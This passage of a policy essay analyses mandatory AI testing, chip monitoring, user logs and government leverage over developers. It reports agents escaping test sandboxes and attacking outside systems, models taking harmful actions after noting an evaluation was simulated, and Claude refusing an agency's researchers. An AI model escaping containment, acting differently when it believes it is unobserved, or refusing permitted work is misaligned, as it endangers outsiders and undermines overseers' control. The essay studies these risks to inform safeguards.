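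Suppose testers now do 100,000 runs a year and one in 20,000 harms an outsider, or 5 accidents in all. If a mandate adds 200,000 runs, the number of accidents will depend on who does the added runs and under what rules.

| Invented scenario | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|
| No mandate | 5 |
| Mandate, with new testers as careful as existing ones | 15 |
| Mandate, with new testers five times as accident-prone | 55 |
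| Careful new testers, and containment rules that cut every accident rate by 90% | 1.5 |
| Accident-prone new testers, and the same containment rules | 5.5 |

With inexperienced testers, even a tenfold improvement in containment only brings the total back to roughly where it started. A government that wants compulsory tests should therefore license or train testers before it increases the number of tests.

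Anthropic's practices for external testers already offer a draft of what containment rules might require. After pausing external cyber tests for "several weeks" (according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ), the company asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision. They should also check that each task has a solution, write the limits into the prompt as instructions, and use a live monitor to end any run that breaks them.

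Such rules would probably have prevented the accidents at Irregular and AISI. It is less certain that they would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents, which got out through an unknown flaw. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. OpenAI now recommends several independent layers of control, so that a single flaw isn't enough to let an agent out.

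A law could apply these rules to developers' internal tests and to every outside tester, whereas Anthropic's conditions bind only its own partners. Not every developer is equally cautious. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that when he explained to a frontier developer how hard it was to obtain unpublished software flaws for a tougher test, the developer suggested that its model could look for new ones on the open internet. A containment rule could forbid that, but a law that demanded results within days would discourage careful containment, because checking a sandbox takes time.

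Regulators could also require simulations wherever these are good enough. Without putting outsiders at risk, Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drawback is that models may recognize they are being evaluated. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network. AISI still allows live internet access but now requires staff to justify it each time.

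Mandatory disclosure might do as much good as containment. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published its own failure, and OpenAI could have kept quiet for longer. But a duty to report would not have been enough, because Anthropic didn't know about the January incident until August. The law would also have to require developers to keep and search their test transcripts.

It could also set a minimum scope for outside reviews. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the missed alert in June, although OpenAI described it in its own report. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.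 At present, each company decides which kind of review it gets.

### What a public report should contain

Even a fully contained test can cause harm if the tester publishes a working jailbreak or enough detail for someone to rebuild a dangerous tool. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool offers little protection when its developer also publishes a full description of how it works.

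The usual practice in software security is to tell the owner of a flawed product privately and publish after a fix. OpenAI roughly followed it. It reported the flaws its agents had found to the maker of the supporting service, helped check the patches, and then published a detailed technical report that left one affected company unnamed. AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing platform its agents had used, before publishing. The practice works less well for a model's dangerous abilities, because there may be no patch. If an open-weight model can help someone make a weapon, publishing the successful prompts would help misusers for as long as copies of the model exist.

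Publishing too little also has drawbacks. In July, Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Readers could see how many runs it had searched but couldn't check its claim about what the models believed, which it later revised. It has since released the Mythos 5 transcript.

Readers can judge a finding without seeing the attack itself. AISI's "19 unsanctioned actions" would mean little without the number of runs, the models involved, the safeguards that were off and the errors in some prompts. An attacker gains almost nothing from these facts. A reasonable division might look like this:

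| Information | Public | Developer or owner of the flawed system | Authority or independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, tools, access and safeguards switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of runs, definition of a failure, set-up errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working attacks and jailbreaks | General description, after a fix | Yes, immediately | Inspection without keeping a copy |
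| Full transcripts | Redacted examples | Relevant parts | Yes, on secured machines |
| Names of victims | With their agreement | As needed for repairs | Yes |
| Hidden test questions and answers | No | No | Yes |
| Detailed steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | No | Cleared specialists only | Cleared specialists only |

Hidden answers belong on this list partly because models being tested may look for published solutions, as OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face.

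The developer shouldn't make the final decision on redactions, since it could cite safety to hide an embarrassing result. A law could guarantee testers the right to publish the facts in the first two rows and let the developer ask for a delay while it fixes a flaw. The delay would need a fixed limit, and an independent reviewer would decide whether to extend it.

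## Monitoring chips, training runs and users

An authority can only test a model that it knows exists. A company training a dangerous model in secret would still need a large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it would have to buy or rent them. Monitoring would let an authority trace those purchases and rentals. But intruders would want access to the permanent records that monitoring would create, and to the remote off switch for chips that some proposals would add.

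### Reports and identity checks

The simplest approach is to make developers report what they train. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe the training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected and how the models did in adversarial tests. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the order relied on a Korean War law that the department had mostly used for one-off surveys of defence industries, so an open-ended reporting duty was unusual. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

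Reporting requirements won't reveal a training run that a company wants to hide, because the company will leave it out of its report. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has the same weakness, since it depends largely on what providers declare. A government file describing how each developer protects its model weights would also be very useful to anyone trying to steal them.

Companies that rent out chips can provide a check on what developers declare. A US rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company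 headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve this before going ahead. The rule also covers customers that train models for companies headquartered in these places, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

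Twelve million units is roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, these would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule doesn't affect small customers. But it applies to customers based on their nationality rather than what they compute, so it wouldn't flag an American company that trained a dangerous model on rented chips. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and that BIS had supported a bill to expand its authority.

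### Where the chips are

Identity checks miss chips smuggled to unreported data centres. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists options including on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

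In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it on a computer near the server.

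Companies and researchers have tried parts of this. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s. Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool to verify their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These examples show that tracking works when the owner cooperates, but they give less evidence of how well it would withstand a smuggler.

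Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's March 2026 text allows "periodic" audits, which could give a company time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice.

### What the chips computed

Knowing where all the world's chips are would not show whether their owners were using them to train a forbidden model or to forecast the weather. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposes a three-part scheme for finding out without making developers reveal their data or models.

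The first is on the chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in, low-level software) briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the owner's own storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy that nobody can turn back into the weights, and keeps the hash for inspectors. If the moments weren't random, the owner could swap in false weights just before each copy.

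In the second part, at the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate copies of the weights. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspectors repeat only a few segments and check that the results roughly match the transcript. They do this on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, where programs can also check whether the run exceeded a limit on computation or used forbidden data.

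Finally, governments track each chip from the factory to its owner, so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. Shavit thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors then take a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers and stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. These physical checks are necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, though rarely without leaving visible damage.

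Inspectors may not need to examine many chips to detect a secret training run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a month. A randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of being one of the 4,000. If chips save a hash every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of having saved at least one. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 60 inspections have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.962^60).

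Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a 10^25-operation run anywhere in the world. This assumes there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If the world had twice as many chips, catching a run of the same size would take about twice as many inspections. Shavit also promises detection only for runs that use at least twice the permitted computation.

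The hardest problem is forged transcripts, because researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking them and Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work. Firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and the scheme doesn't cover people who fine-tune an existing model on a few chips or run stolen weights. Fleet Intelligence and similar products verify which chips a customer has and where they are, which is a much easier task.

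The scheme would also give thieves more to steal, because each stored copy of the weights is a partly or nearly finished model. Shavit discusses these copies mainly as an expense. Developers may keep such copies anyway, but under the scheme they couldn't delete them until the inspectors had finished.

### Systems that can switch a chip off

So far, these systems mostly report information. A system that can also disable chips gives much more power to the authority and to anyone who takes over the system. In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its operating licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia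 dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

A reporting system can also become a way to disable chips, even if nobody designed it for that. In one version of Shavit's scheme, the chip sends each hash to a central server and can't resume work until the server acknowledges it. Anyone who blocked the server could then stop the chips. Storing the hashes on the chip avoids this. A more invasive version would require a trusted server to approve training code before a chip could run it. Nvidia has already used this kind of control over hardware, limiting cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips through firmware.

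| System | What the authority gains | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | A list of large training runs | A guide to the most valuable models and their protection |
| Location checks | The approximate position of each chip | A map of data centres, or false positions that hide smuggled chips |
| Hashes and transcripts | Evidence of what chips computed | Very little from the hashes, but models and data from the transcripts |
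| Operating licences | The power to stop unlicensed chips | The power to shut down lawful chips or license smuggled ones |
| Approval of code | The power to refuse a training program | The power to block lawful work or approve malicious code |

An intruder in a reporting system can learn secrets or falsify records but can't stop the chips, whereas one in a licensing system could shut down a competitor's data centres or hold them to ransom.

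Licensing can also cause harm without an intruder. Suppose chips must renew their licences every 30 days and the renewals are spread evenly. If the licensing server fails for three days, 10% of the chips stop. If licences last only a day, all of them stop. Longer licences make such failures less damaging, but they also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

A promise that a chip only reports also depends on who controls its firmware. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key, or a government that pressured the manufacturer, could use an update to add a function that disables the chip. This risk exists wherever a manufacturer can update its chips, with or without a monitoring law.

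### Keys under doormats

Security experts had a similar argument with governments over encryption. In 2015, American and British leaders wanted technology companies to guarantee the authorities access to encrypted data. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Keys under doormats* that this "exceptional access" would make everyone less secure. Companies would have to keep keys that they would otherwise delete, so one theft could expose years of old messages. The extra functions would make systems more complex and therefore more likely to have flaws. The keys would also attract the most capable attackers. Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but the police wanted access too quickly for that.

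The paper's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a master key for the US government. In 1997, many of the same experts studied such schemes and concluded that nobody knew how to build one securely at the necessary scale. Governments had abandoned the idea by 2000. The FBI's 1992 warning that wiretaps would be useless within three years without such measures turned out to be wrong. But because Clipper never came into wide use, it can't show how often intruders would have exploited it.

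A wiretapping case in Athens is better evidence of that. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct it from parliamentary records in *The Athens Affair*. In early 2003, Vodafone Greece upgraded its telephone switches, the computers that connect calls, with software from the manufacturer Ericsson. The upgrade included a wiretapping function for the police. Vodafone hadn't bought the program for ordering taps, which would also have kept a record of them. Activating the function was supposed to require hardware, software and passwords costing millions of dollars, according to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006).

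In August 2004, intruders installed software that controlled the wiretapping function directly and hid the taps from Vodafone's staff. They tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, until March 2005. Vodafone found out only because some text messages failed to arrive. The company then removed the rogue software, which probably alerted the intruders, and it lost important logs. In 2007, it was still unclear who they were and whether they'd had help from inside Vodafone.

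The Salt Typhoon intrusions are a more recent example. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several American telecoms companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The agencies did not say that the hackers had got in through the wiretap systems.

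In Athens, the wiretap function made the break-in far more damaging, and in the American case, the hackers took records connected with lawful surveillance, among other data. But neither case establishes that a wiretap function let the intruders in. People also remember these cases because they went badly, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. Another of Abelson's examples is less selective. When the US National Security Agency tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretap requirements, it found security problems in every one submitted.

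### How far the argument applies to chips

The objection about complexity is weaker for chips. Abelson and colleagues worried about hundreds of thousands of developers adding access to millions of products. AI chips come from a few manufacturers and most go to data-centre operators, so many fewer people would have to implement the system correctly. Wiretaps are also hard to test because they have to be secret, whereas a regulator could openly invite researchers to attack a location check.

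A location check also collects no content, so someone who steals its records learns where a data centre is but gets no prompts or model weights. A chip that can only send reports would be safer still. Ping-based checks don't quite meet that standard, because the chip has to process an incoming message, and a flaw in how it does so could let an attacker in.

The warning about concentrated targets applies fully to systems that disable chips, because one signing key could control a very large number of them. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes a way to unlock encrypted devices that is deliberately laborious to use on a mass scale. The police need approval from several "custodians" to identify a set of delegates, and must then physically find the delegates' devices. A government could similarly reduce the risk partly by requiring several independent bodies to sign any order to disable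 a chip. This safeguard would slow each order, which would rarely matter for a smuggled chip but might matter if the government had to stop a dangerous training run within minutes.

Jurisdiction is at least as difficult for chips as for messages. Abelson and colleagues asked whether French and German organisations would use systems that gave the US government access to their data when they could buy local ones. If the US government can disable a chip in Singapore, the Chinese government may want the same power over chips sold in China. A manufacturer would then have to refuse one government or build in two sets of keys.

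### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips but published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied the allegation and says its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that supporters don't want those things either, and that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. This overstates the bill. The clause the fund quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a later law, such as the one Foster plans, could require one. But the fund is right that this bill doesn't require a kill switch, so Nvidia's slogan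 is a much better argument against Foster's next bill than against this one.

The industry also objects on grounds of feasibility and trust. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. However, Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use a tracking tool, which makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible.

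Trust is harder to settle. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports the association's argument that rushing unproven security features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. A foreign buyer can't easily verify that a tracker only reports a chip's location. Shavit suggests open-source designs for the part of the chip that checks its firmware, so that outsiders could look for backdoors. Buyers would still have to trust that the chip they received matched the published design.

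The bill is close to becoming law. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final version, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

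The March text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would cover only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The Act would therefore help against smuggling but give the US government no information about training runs inside the United States.

### What user logs catch and expose

A developer's logs might reveal that someone is using a released model to plan an attack, which chip tracking can't do. The logs usually contain prompts, answers and account details, and they can show patterns that no single prompt reveals, such as hundreds of failed jailbreaks or a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a plan. AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards, for example, triggered many warnings. Developers can also search past logs, as Anthropic did when it checked its transcripts for break-ins.

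A patient misuser can avoid attention by spreading the work over many accounts or, like the group that got into Mythos, by staying away from suspicious subjects. Developers have no logs from people who run open or stolen weights on their own machines.

Logs also contain a lot about innocent people. Suppose users have 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 10 of these are serious attempts to cause mass harm. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a law required developers to forward every flagged conversation to the government, more than 99.9% of the conversations it received would be harmless. Human reviewers at the company could remove most of the harmless ones first, but they would have to read them to do so.

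The longer developers keep the logs, the more a thief could take. At the same rate of 10 million conversations a day, a thief could take 300 million from a developer that keeps them for 30 days, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, and 3.65 billion from one that keeps them for a year. But a developer that deletes everything after 30 days could miss an attack that someone prepared slowly over six months. Developers could reduce the danger by deleting ordinary conversations early and keeping only those that reviewers found suspicious.

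Thieves and dishonest employees might obtain the logs, but police can also seek them with a warrant, and parties to a lawsuit can ask a court for them. In May 2025, the US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so a company may be unable to keep a promise to delete data. A company can also agree to share information with a government, as Anthropic does with the US government about malicious activity. A government could use a broad agreement of this kind to watch the whole population.

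The exceptional-access argument applies most directly to logs, because they hold readable content and the authorities may want it quickly. Abelson and colleagues extend their warning to systems that give police direct access to unencrypted data. They cite a case in which Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out who was under suspicion. A central government database of flagged AI users would attract misusers for the same reason, because they could check whether they had been noticed. Leaving the logs with each developer and having the authorities request records about particular accounts would be slower but safer, because no single database would hold every company's flagged users.

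## How a government could use oversight powers to coerce developers

A government that decides when an AI developer may release its next model could coerce the developer almost as effectively as one that can switch off its chips, and it would need no special hardware. An official could hint that approval would come sooner if the developer accepted a military contract, dropped a lawsuit or stopped criticising the president.

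The argument that compulsory oversight invites this kind of coercion runs as follows:

1. A release date is worth a great deal to a developer.
2. An authority that can delay a release, or attach conditions to it, can therefore extract other things from the developer.
3. Vague standards let officials hide an improper motive behind a safety reason.
4. Developers will give in before a court can rule.

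### What a release date is worth

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that developers recover the cost of training a frontier model in its first few months of broad availability. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he concludes that every week of delay threatens their business model. Developers must pay their bills whether or not they have a new model to sell. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly over the decade, that 80% comes to about $3.5 billion a month.

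Delay isn't always so expensive, though. A developer's older models keep earning money, and developers sometimes hold a model back by choice, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos to only a limited number of companies. A delay also does less damage if competitors have to wait too, because they can't use the time to win over the developer's customers with a new model of their own. The power to delay one company at will therefore gives a government much more leverage than a fixed waiting period for everyone.

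To illustrate the second premise, suppose a developer thinks refusing a demand has a 50% chance of delaying its release by eight weeks, and each week of delay would cost it $100 million. Its expected loss from refusing is $400 million, so on financial grounds alone it should accept any demand that would cost less.

A threat to delay a launch works only if officials are willing to carry it out, which could anger the model's customers, including other parts of the government. The same leverage can serve a legitimate purpose, because a developer might refuse to make a fix that meant missing its launch date unless the authority could delay the launch anyway. So the authority abuses this leverage only when it demands something unrelated to the danger or treats similar models differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

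### Vague standards and slow courts

American broadcasting shows how a vague standard can become a tool for pressure long after lawmakers wrote it. Broadcasters need the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to renew their licences and to approve any merger that involves a licence. The test for both is "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Benjamin (2026), in *Making Broadcast Content Regulation Aggressive Again*, describes how the FCC left most content regulation dormant from Reagan's presidency through Biden's. The second Trump administration then took more interest in regulating content than any of those administrations had. Benjamin notes that the FCC could have abandoned its restraint at any time, so broadcasters' freedom had depended more on that restraint than on the law.

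Vague wording can also have an innocent explanation, because nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability a future model might have. Courts therefore need some way to tell an honest judgment from a pretext. In *Policing Expressive Governance*, Grossi (2026) looks at the sequence of events, whether the government singled out one target, and whether its response was disproportionate. Grossi would have courts require clear legal authority for such measures, shift part of the burden of proof to the government, and presume distortion when the government targets companies that carry other people's speech. Genuine management decisions would keep their usual protection.

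Courts can strike down even informal pressure. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission on youth morality had no power to ban books, but it told distributors that the attorney general would act if they didn't comply. The Supreme Court found this unconstitutional in 1963, as Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) recounts. The ruling came seven years after the state created the commission, and few frontier models would still be worth selling after that long. The precedent protects publications, and it is less clear how far it would protect the release of an AI model.

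Companies don't always give in. When President Trump attacked several large law firms, some made deals with him, many of which included promises of free legal work for causes he supports. Others sued, and they keep winning in court, according to Techdirt. But Techdirt also cites the legal commentator David Lat's finding that large firms are mostly absent from challenges to the administration's policies, so the pressure seems to have worked on firms that never received an order.

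### Why the government suspended Fable 5

Both sides of the debate cite the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which followed a directive Anthropic received on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department issued the directive under export-control law, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive American technology, not under the executive order of 2 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

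The directive barred only foreign nationals (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). But Anthropic couldn't check which of its users were American, so it had to disable the models for everyone, as Ball explains in *Leviathan Waking*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

The immediate cause was the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told White House officials about it himself. Page describes a model giving out classified information about cyberattacks, which would be far more serious than the minor flaws in Anthropic's account. Ball adds that officials first demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model and that Anthropic didn't. He says it is unclear why, or how specifically officials had explained their concern.

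The government therefore had a security reason, whatever else influenced it. On Grossi's criteria, the evidence for a reprisal is mixed. The order came after months of quarrels between Anthropic and the administration, but only a few days after a specific warning. Although it named one company, the government soon afterwards asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials had become nervous about powerful models in general. Whether the response was disproportionate depends on Anthropic's claim that much weaker models could produce the same exploit. If independent testers confirmed that claim, the order would be much harder to defend as a safety measure.

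*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the models returned three weeks after the suspension, with a new classifier in place and Anthropic having agreed to report malicious activity. Both steps are plausibly related to security, so neither looks like an unrelated concession. But Anthropic accepted them while two of its best models were off the market, and the reporting agreement gives the government information about the company's users.

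### Ball's case that voluntary testing became pre-approval

Ball was at first open to government testing. In *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), Ball and Frazier argued that the administration had no authority to require vetting but could build a voluntary scheme from tools that CAISI and the cybersecurity agency CISA already had. CAISI announced its three newest testing agreements the day the piece was published, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

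Trump refused to sign an early draft of the June executive order because he thought it too burdensome. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by TheZvi, collects reactions to the version he signed. According to Ball, the only major change was to cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Ball thought the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". His main objection was to the classified thresholds, because most of a developer's staff have no security clearance and couldn't know whether the order covered the model they were training. He also doubted that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer.

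The policy analyst Neil Chilson read the same text more favourably. He thought it was right to reject compulsory licensing and that the shorter review period gave developers more certainty. But he noted that it sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's advice on which trusted partners may receive the model after the review. If the decision took 45 days and the advice 20, a "30-day" review would take 95 days. Chilson warned that officials could use these gaps to favour some developers over others.

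After the Fable 5 order, Ball argued in *Leviathan Waking* that Anthropic had, on paper, every reason to think it could release the model. The testing programme was voluntary and did not yet exist. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had recently praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 broadly available, although he considered it about as capable as Mythos. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a government go-ahead, and the government stopped it. Ball concluded that in practice "you do need an explicit green light from the government now". He said he couldn't pretend to be angry about this, and he partly blamed Anthropic for making itself a political enemy of the administration.

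OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of users at the government's request. Ball later wrote in "What Should Be Done", an essay that SmarterX quotes at length, that the order had really established "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" and that events had proved him right. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

The order, however, disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) links that clause to the administration's emphasis on American competitiveness and on cooperation instead of mandates. The administration can also point out that neither intervention came from the voluntary programme.

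Ropes & Gray takes a position between the two, warning that developers could come to feel obliged to comply with the order's review periods and its tier of trusted partners. When Trump signed the order, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman argued that developers who want federal contracts would have a further reason to take part.

Ball is right that a sensible developer in late June 2026 would not have released a comparable model without asking the government. He is less convincing when he treats the order as the cause, because the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter if Trump had never signed the order. More accurately, the government used other powers to enforce a kind of approval alongside its voluntary programme. If a developer declined the programme, released a similar model and met no resistance, that would be good evidence that the government had stopped enforcing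 this approval.

Ball also has a stake in the question. He announced on 18 June that he was joining OpenAI, whose model the government then held back, though he says the views in "What Should Be Done" are his own. He predicted that the approach would break the AI industry within three to six months. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 within weeks, too soon to test the prediction properly.

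### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case began when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and defended its refusal in public. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The designation let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products, but did not affect whether Anthropic could release a model to the public.

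Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and has won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. The law at issue in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat and called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation". The court has since permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation.

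On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. The majority held that the law does not require hostile intent. It also concluded that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of one contract term and had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy.

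The Pentagon had some evidence of a practical problem. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court's majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

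The two courts read the same record but disagreed about why the government had acted, which shows how hard it is to prove a motive even with a lawsuit and months of evidence. A company can refuse a contract term because of the views it expresses in public, so it is hard to distinguish punishing the refusal from punishing the views. It is reasonable to see the episode as a customer dropping a difficult supplier, but that explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic better than it explains why the Pentagon also acted against contractors who use Anthropic's products.

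On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the second designation as binding in the meantime.

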